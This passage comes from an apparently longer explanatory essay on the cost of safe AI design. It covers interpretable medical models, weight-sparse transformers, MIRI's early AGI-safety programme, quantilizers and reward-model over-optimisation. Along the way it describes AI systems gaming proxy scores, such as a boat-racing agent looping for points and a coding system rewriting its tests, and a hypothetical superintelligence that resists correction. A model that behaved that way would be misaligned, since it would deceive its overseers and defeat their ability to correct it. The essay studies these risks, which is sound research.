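Here, $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is a finding such as age, and $f_j$ is the curve showing how that finding changes the risk. The function $g$ converts a probability into log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line and there are no pairs.

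The training procedure fits the single-finding curves first. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of findings that would improve the prediction. The 46 findings form 1,035 possible pairs. The final model used ten of these, so it had 56 terms. A doctor can view each single-finding term as a graph and each pair as a heat map.

For a patient from a population with a 10% average risk of death, the prediction starts at −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a very high fever adds about 1. If everything else about the patient contributes nothing, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. A doctor can see how much of the increase came from age and how much from the fever, and can disagree with either number.

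The additive models did slightly better than the opaque methods on pneumonia. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the version with pairs was practically level with the best of them:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
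| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. If the 1990s network led logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, it would have scored around 0.86, and the additive model with pairs would have made up most of the difference. Some of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from its flexible curves. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided continuous measurements such as age into ranges by hand, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01.

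The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers could see this on a graph. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk too, and suspected that these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. The original project had missed both patterns. If the researchers are right, the 1990s team was correct to worry that the data held other errors like the asthma rule.

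In this one domain, hospitals avoided exposing patients to unknown errors by not using the neural network. They gave up only a modest amount of accuracy, because the readable models of the 1990s were already close to the network. About twenty years later, they could have had nearly all of the accuracy in a form that doctors could check. That improvement depended on researchers continuing to work on readable models, which a decision not to use a network does not by itself ensure.

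Errors in a readable model can still be hard to fix or find. The graph shows that the asthma term is wrong, but the right value cannot be estimated from the data, which contain few or no asthmatics who went without intensive care. An expert has to choose the value, and setting it to zero would still understate the danger because it would treat asthmatics as average patients. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to check one by one, and Caruana and colleagues instead examined the terms that mattered most for three individual patients. That can explain a prediction, but an error that affects only a few unusual patients could easily go unnoticed.

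### Is the trade-off a myth?

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more generally that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She argued that when such data is carefully prepared, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

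Allowing only readable models may not noticeably lower the best achievable accuracy. Rudin pointed out that for many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model also helps researchers find mistakes in the data, and correcting these can improve the next version. In the pneumonia data, for example, an odd graph led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had coded every rate in that range as normal.

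The pneumonia results fit Rudin's argument well, but critics have questioned the value of readability. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands, and that doctors should care more about whether a system has been shown to be reliable. That standard is reasonable when a trial can test the system in the conditions where doctors will use it. But in pneumonia triage, a model would have scored better on the tests available before a trial by making the dangerous error.

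Being able to read a model may not help people notice its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people models that predicted apartment prices. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The doctors in the pneumonia project had the advantage of knowing that asthma is dangerous, but in a subject where nobody knows the right answer, a wrong rule might look as plausible as a correct one.

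Rudin accepted that readable models are harder to build for images and other raw data, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Much of what happens inside a language model also means nothing by itself. The 46 findings in the pneumonia data were concepts doctors had chosen in advance. A language model has to form its own concepts from tokens during training, so a designer who wants a readable model has to influence how it forms them.

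### Language models with most of their connections removed

Some early AGI theorists objected to opaque networks altogether, but today's leading language models are all neural networks, so researchers have tried to make these networks easier to read. Earlier attempts included models in which fewer units are active at once and transformers trained to follow simple program-like steps. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried removing almost all of a model's connections. They wanted to counter the tendency of ordinary networks to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts.

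An ordinary (dense) transformer has almost no weights equal to zero. The OpenAI team started with a dense model and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each grid of numbers and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections per unit, it is hard to spread a concept across many units, which favors storing it in one place.

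The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could do the job. They removed units by freezing them at their average value and checked whether the model could still perform the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

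The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the quotation has to close. The models still did the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuits.

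Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model kept track of nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The team reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list incorrectly, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The asthma rule had helped the pneumonia researchers in a similar way, by showing them how a model would go wrong before anyone relied on it.

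The sacrifice is far larger than in the pneumonia case. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. A $1 million training run would therefore cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and every answer would also be far more expensive. A developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a much weaker model. On this evidence, Rudin's claim does not extend to language models.

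Larger sparse models give a better combination of capability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Human effort is another constraint. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues also say that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, a sparse model could be faithful and still too complicated for anyone to understand.

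Follow-up work has examined whether people can understand the nonzero weights individually. A circuit explains one task, but the same weight can play different roles in many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights from OpenAI's sparse coding model and from a sparse model trained on simple stories, with dense models for comparison. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in the dense ones. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but it doesn't reduce their cost.

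Waiting for readable models to catch up may help less here than it did with pneumonia, because a laboratory that gave up dense models until then could be waiting indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect better training methods and software to make sparse models more efficient, but think these models are unlikely ever to match dense ones. Today's chips are much faster at multiplying full grids of numbers than at picking out a few scattered ones.

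The OpenAI team therefore also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the two together, along with "bridges" that translate each model's internal state into the other's at each stage. In the quotation-mark task, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second test, on punctuation in code, had a weaker effect. The team suggests keeping training costs down by training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. The developer would still be using the dense model, and would understand only part of how it works.

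## Rejecting evolutionary search and opaque networks in early AGI plans

The pneumonia researchers rejected one neural network for one medical task, but in 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people trying to build AGI should reject neural networks in general, along with evolutionary search, even though he considered them among the most powerful techniques in the field. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published the argument in 2008 as the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in a book on global catastrophic risks.

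### A target that has to survive every rewrite

No general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program multiplies numbers correctly. Yudkowsky (2006) argued in a draft chapter that engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will hold a 30-ton truck, not predict whether any possible structure would. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers often worked more like alchemists, who expected gold without knowing what mechanism would produce it. He feared that they might build an intelligent system by piling up working algorithms, and then believe on equally vague grounds that it would be friendly.

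He objected to neural networks because their users cannot see how they reach decisions. He illustrated the danger with a well-known story that he warned might be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and researchers took 100 photos of forest with tanks and 100 without. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. But all the tank photos came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photos had the same flaw as the training photos, as in the pneumonia case.

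Yudkowsky expected a bigger version of this problem in AGI. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and basing their values on the result. While such a machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it became far more capable, it might get the same signal by covering everything in tiny pictures of smiling faces. Its early behaviour would not show whether it valued human happiness or just images of smiles, and by the time its programmers could tell, it might be able to stop them from correcting it.

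Evolutionary programming starts with a population of programs, scores them on a task, keeps the best, changes them at random and repeats. Yudkowsky objected that the resulting code does what people asked most of the time, in the circumstances they tested, but may also do something else. Suppose researchers evolve a program to sort lists, and none of their test lists contains the same item twice. A program that sorts correctly and also deletes duplicates would get a perfect score.

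Programmers can usually live with such faults, because they can fix them when they turn up. Yudkowsky was thinking of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code and the improved version then does the same. If one rewrite slightly changes the target, the next version works towards the changed target and has no reason to restore the old one. If each rewrite has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of corrupting the target, the chance that the target is intact after $n$ rewrites is

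$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a failure rate of one in 1,000 per rewrite, which would be excellent for most software, the target has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Raising that chance to 99% requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Yudkowsky wanted a target that each rewrite preserves precisely rather than one that usually survives.

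A capable system might protect its own goal, since changing it would make the original goal less likely to be met. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky suggested that this protection would come too late, because a system built on shallow insight would at first improve itself haphazardly, and its values could drift. Once it could guarantee its own rewrites, it would lock in whatever values it had by then.

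Yudkowsky ruled out such effective techniques partly because he thought self-improvement might be very fast, leaving no time to repair a bad foundation. He also thought that developers could not add friendliness to a finished design. He most feared a collection of mature, public techniques that together produced unfriendly AI, and that nobody could use for friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. Powerful techniques made this worse, because a method that works without being understood lets people reach AGI before they know how to control it. He argued that more computing power has the same effect, since it makes brute force easier without making the result friendly.

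### Inspecting the algorithm and its goal

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) applied the same preference to ordinary software. They imagined a bank that uses a learning algorithm to judge mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution, it may be almost impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor can read the series of questions that leads to each decision, and might discover that it relies on addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

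A decision tree does not solve a further difficulty with AGI, which is that the designers of a general system cannot foresee every situation it will meet. A bank, by contrast, can list the kinds of decision its software will make. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that the designers would have to verify what the system was trying to do, because they could not check its behaviour in every setting in advance. This kind of inspection is much harder, because even an auditor who can read every line of a planning program still has to work out which outcomes it would favour in situations nobody has foreseen.

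MIRI knew that choosing readable methods meant giving up some capability. Its *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) observed that many of the most powerful methods in AI were also among the least transparent. Readable models for pneumonia later performed almost as well as opaque ones, but nobody had a readable method that came close to AGI.

### The demand for proof

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed an engineering discipline to address these concerns. Its grand challenge was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They did not think rules of behaviour could do this, because a system smarter than its makers could probably get around any rule. For similar reasons, they regarded sealing a system off from the world as a stopgap. They thought the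 system's goals had to be safe from the beginning and that, ideally, each generation would produce a proof, open to outside checking, that it and its next upgrade were safe.

Yampolskiy and Fox also considered AGI research without careful safety design unethical, and wanted review boards like those that oversee medical experiments. A board would let narrow projects such as mail sorting go ahead, but could supervise, limit or ban work that might lead to AGI. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists there agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA and prohibited some dangerous experiments, and Yampolskiy and Fox say scientists have largely followed those rules.

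Proving an upgrade safe runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write $\Box P$ for "the system can prove $P$". The theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where $T$ is the system's own set of axioms and rules, and $\vdash$ means "proves". Suppose that an AI is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and acts only when it has proved an action safe. The AI cannot check each of the successor's future proofs, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. But if it could prove that guarantee for every statement, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. It can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the one before.

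Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged this obstacle and others. A single bug or a hardware fault that appeared after the design was finished could void the guarantee, and errors multiply as systems get more complex. They also reported that several AI researchers, including Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, thought the challenge might be unsolvable.

### MIRI's attempt to find other foundations

Yudkowsky's *Technical definitions of FAI*, a 2005 mailing-list post, divided friendly AI into four problems. The first was to specify a kind of invariant (a property that stays the same through every rewrite) that a self-improving system could prove it keeps to. The second was to build a system that does this. The third was to find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and the fourth was to "intend something good".

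In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should do it by gathering people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. The following year, MIRI published a technical agenda that focused on basic questions rather than on proving a particular machine safe. These included how an agent should reason about a successor smarter than itself, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and how designers could build a system that does not resist correction.

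The programme produced some mathematical results, including logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016. This procedure assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It also learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable, a weaker form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. But it is far too slow to use, and it does not show how to build an AGI or give one a safe goal.

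In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work, most of which it kept private. This project went furthest in giving up capable techniques, because it sought entirely new foundations for optimisation that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem, he thought, was that the work was moving too slowly to be ready before other people built AGI.

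His verdict covered the directions begun in 2017, but not the 2014 agenda, parts of which continued. MIRI did not conclude that mainstream methods were safe, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals. But some of its staff were studying how to align systems built with ordinary machine learning. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced Evan Hubinger's survey of 11 proposals for doing this. Hubinger judged each one partly on whether it could compete with less safe methods in training cost and performance, which are two parts of the alignment tax.

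By 2024 MIRI had gone from giving up a technique to trying to stop everyone from building smarter-than-human AI. Its main effort was now policy and public communication, aimed at getting governments to halt progress towards such systems. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* justified the change by arguing that if people cannot speed up alignment, they have to slow down capabilities. The same reader wondered whether an organisation that had probably hired for technical skill could do political work.

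### The case for building first

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, published the best-known reply in 2010, in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the view that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI would probably end the human race. He found no clear written argument for this view, so he put one together. In his version, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly. It would then probably end up with one of the many possible kinds of mind that do not fit human values, which are complex and fragile, and humans would not survive.

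Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. He also questioned what "provably" could mean, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions that somebody has to judge. He thought that advanced AGI carried significant risks, but that researchers would learn to manage them and develop a useful theory of safety by building early AGI systems and studying how they behaved.

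Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had a similar worry. He told Yudkowsky that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than building the first AGI. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* added that people would make compromises and errors when implementing even a provably friendly design, so the finished system would need the same everyday safety measures as any other.

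Yudkowsky answered some of these objections. To people who said it was too early to make progress, he replied that an unready field needed to get ready as fast as possible, because the risk would arrive whether or not it was ready. He wanted the creation of AI to become "the exact application of an exact art". *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* addresses the objection that careless projects would beat careful ones. Yudkowsky suspected that people who raised it vividly imagined losing the race but not making a fatal mistake themselves.

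That may be a fair account of their psychology, but it does not answer the objection. If a careless project builds AGI first, a careful project that is years behind has prevented nothing. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his own chapter, where he argued that AIs deliberately capped at a fixed level of ability would "cancel out of the equation" unless they could defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them. A friendly AI that arrived too late would also make no difference, so his plan needed the restricted methods to produce AGI quickly as well as safely.

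*Neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) disputes the premise that the networks themselves are the problem. It argues that a trained network is hard to understand mostly because it encodes so much complicated information, and that "black box" is a misleading name because researchers can examine every weight. If this is right, an AGI built some other way would contain about as much complicated information and might be nearly as hard to understand. MIRI could then have given up the capabilities of neural networks for little gain in transparency. OpenAI's sparse models provide evidence for both sides, because their circuits were easier to read but some abilities may still have no simple description.

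### What the success of deep learning settles

In 2012 a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks went on to outperform other methods in speech, translation and language, and MIRI's search for other foundations produced nothing that could compete with them. Rejecting opaque networks therefore meant giving up far more than the few points of accuracy at stake in the pneumonia case, and the loss came close to the maximum alignment tax.

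The failure is weaker evidence that no readable route to AGI exists, because a small group searched for only three or four years. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020, including the cost of moving its staff during the pandemic, and industry was already spending vastly more on neural networks.

Parts of the safety argument have held up well, and the success of large networks on capability does not show that it was wrong. Researchers still cannot understand most of what happens inside a large network. Evolutionary search did not become the main route to advanced AI, but Yudkowsky's objection to it also applies to reinforcement learning, which likewise strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The coding system that rewrites its tests has the same fault as the sorting program that deletes duplicates.

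Goertzel and Legg were right that researchers would learn a great deal from real systems. Nobody could have studied reward hacking in language models, or traced the circuit that closes a quotation, before such models existed. Experience has also weakened one of Yudkowsky's worries, because language models are good at working out what people mean. But a model may not act on what it understands. Experiments on today's systems also may not carry over to much more capable ones, just as the tank network passed all its makers' tests and later failed.

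The claim that the target must be perfectly preserved is the least tested part of the argument. It assumes that a system rewrites itself many times and nobody can step in. So far, developers have trained and tested each new model before relying on it, which gives them a chance to notice changes. Suppose, as before, that one rewrite in 1,000 corrupts the target, but that developers catch and repair 99% of the corruptions. The chance that the target is intact after 1,000 rewrites then rises from 37% to 99%, even without a proof that rewrites preserve it. If the system is so opaque that developers catch only half of the corruptions, the chance is about 61%.

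## Limiting how hard a system optimises: quantilizers

The machine that covers everything in smiling faces has a flawed goal, but it does so much damage because it is so good at finding ways to meet that goal. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed leaving the flawed goal in place and weakening the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her design, the quantilizer, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a set of good actions instead of looking for the best one.

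### Why the highest-scoring action is dangerous

Reward hacking is possible because a score a designer can write down is usually only a proxy for what people want. MIRI's example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists real cases, such as a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling one spot to hit the same boost and never finished the race.

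Searching harder makes this problem worse. Write an action's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is the error. An action can reach the top of the ranking through a high $V$, a high $X$ or both, so the top action is probably one that the score overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

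$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, an action that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The designer gets less value than the score indicates, but higher-scoring actions are still better on average. Maximising the score becomes dangerous when the errors are linked to harm. If crashing the market is one of the most profitable things a trader can do, true value falls as the system gets closer to the maximum score.

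### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives every action a probability and which the designer trusts to be fairly safe. It could consist of the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and keeps the top ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction $q$. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability:

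$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. With $q = 0.1$, the system chooses from the top 10% of what the human might have done. With $q = 1$, it imitates the human. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximiser, though it can still choose only actions the base allows.

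Suppose a system has to reduce cancer rates. It could do this by making people die of something else first, and a badly specified goal might give that plan a very high score. Human researchers would almost never choose it, so a quantilizer based on them is unlikely to choose it either.

A quantilizer is a more exact version of a satisficer, which settles for any action that is good enough. A plain satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach its threshold. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximiser would be bizarre under the base distribution.

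### The guarantee

A quantilizer can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base. Let $c(a)$ be any cost that the score leaves out, provided that it is never negative. Then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much harm as acting on the base distribution. The designer does not need to know what the harm is or how wrong the score is for this bound to hold.

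Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better score for the same protection. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why. If no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, the highest score comes from raising the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to that limit and dropping all the others.

The guarantee requires that costs are never negative. Suppose that half of the base actions bring an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100, so the average cost under the base is zero. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ chooses only harmful actions, at an average cost of 100. Carey proves that when unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base comes with a guarantee.

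### What a safer setting loses

Suppose that scores under the base are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that one base action in a million causes a disaster. The top fraction $q$ then has a mean score of $1 - q/2$:

| Fraction $q$ | Mean score | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 |

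Going from imitation to $q = 0.1$ nearly doubles the score and raises the possible risk tenfold, but lowering $q$ further to 0.001 adds less than 0.05 to the score and weakens the guarantee another hundredfold.

These are the risks in the worst case, where all the disastrous actions score near the top. If the disastrous actions were spread evenly among the scores, the risk would stay at one in a million for any $q$. But a designer who does not trust the score should plan for the worst case, because cheating often produces a very high score.

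The expected-harm test shows when the last step is worth taking. It adds 0.0495 in value and up to 0.00099 in the probability of disaster, so in the worst case it pays only if the disaster is less than 50 times as bad as a perfect score is good. More generally, if a disaster costs $L$, the value that the designer can count on is

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{L}{10^6\,q}$$

This is highest at $q = \sqrt{2L/10^6}$. If a disaster is 5,000 times as bad as a perfect score is good, the best setting is $q = 0.1$. If it is 500,000 times as bad, the best setting is $q = 1$, which means the designer should stick to imitation.

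Restraint appears to sacrifice little performance when scores are evenly spread, because no action can score more than 1. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top 10% would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1% about 3.4. A designer who stayed at $q = 0.1$ instead of moving to $q = 0.001$ would give up nearly half of the available gain.

### A test on three simulated tasks

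Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks whose scores were deliberately poor measures of the intended goal. A car in a valley earned points for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach the finish quickly. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward instead of moving forward. A pinball player received the ordinary game score, which it could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, something the designer did not want. People recorded between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations of each task, and Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring ones.

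Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the real objective. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, which a trained network only approximates. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem.

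### Choosing the best of n samples

Developers can get almost the same effect without special training. The forum post *explained simply quantilizers* notes that they can draw $n$ actions from the base and take the one with the highest score. With a language model, this means generating $n$ answers to a question and letting a second model pick the best.

The guarantee carries over. The system can choose an action only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times its base probability:

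$$P(a \text{ is chosen}) \le n\,\gamma(a), \quad \text{so} \quad E[c] \le n\,E_\gamma[c]$$

This is the quantilizer's bound with $n$ in place of $1/q$. In the worked example, the best of ten samples has a mean score of 0.909, compared with 0.95 for a quantilizer with the same bound. At $n = 1{,}000$ the mean scores are 0.9990 and 0.9995, so the simpler method scores only slightly lower.

### Penalising distance from a reference model

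Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so developers need another way to keep it close to a trusted starting point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the aim as maximising reward while penalising deviation from the base model. In symbols, training looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing outputs) that maximises

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

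Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The penalty also keeps the model's output varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that maximising reward alone makes a language model collapse into a degenerate one, because expected reward is highest when the model produces only the top-scoring text.

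A KL penalty resembles a quantilizer but protects less against rare disasters. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas a KL limit applies only to an average. Suppose that training raises an output's probability from one in a million to 1%. The output becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence from the base is only about 0.08, far below the $\log(1/q) \approx 2.3$ of a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. If that output is a disaster, its risk is a thousand times the maximum that this quantilizer would allow.

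Training will exploit this gap if the error in the score is big enough. If the score wrongly gives that one output 10,000 points, producing it 1% of the time raises the average by 100 points for almost no penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful than it.

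Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for quantilizers. The limit on each action's probability still holds, because it does not depend on the size of the errors. But Kwa and colleagues consider a system that selects actions scoring above a threshold, where the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than it does. They show that raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back down to that of the base distribution, so the designer would be accepting more risk for no benefit.

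This may not be a problem with existing reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for strange text that would get an extreme score. A model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They expect that other scores, such as the profits of a trading system, could be heavy-tailed.

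### What happens when training pushes too hard

Light tails do not prevent over-optimisation, in which the true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers, used the proxies to select answers or to train a model to produce them, and scored the results with the gold model.

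The gold score rose at first and then fell. For the best of $n$ samples, it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures the early improvement and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) measures how quickly over-optimisation sets in. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the fall happens because the proxy's errors are not independent of true value, so the answers it overrates most are often bad in other ways.

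More training data for the proxy reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also finds over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

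Stopping at the peak has no alignment tax, because the developer gives up only a misleading gain in score. But the peak is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because an event that happens once in 1,000 answers barely changes an average over ordinary questions. If the peak came at $n = 1{,}000$ in the worked example, the guarantee would already allow a catastrophe as often as once in 1,000 answers.

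More recent work asks how far a developer can safely push. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They tested how the improvement depends on $M$ with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 samples per question, and the formula fitted well. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further improvement and risks making things worse. Extra data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Their experiments also used a gold model in place of people, so the pattern may differ for real human preferences.

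Other researchers want to keep the benefit of large $n$ without the decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Its method scores unfamiliar answers pessimistically, and its results keep improving as $n$ grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer kind of selection on models that control robots. The system picks at random from 75 candidates, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the best. In one condition, this raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. These modest improvements came with a slightly lower proxy score.

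### When the base is not safe

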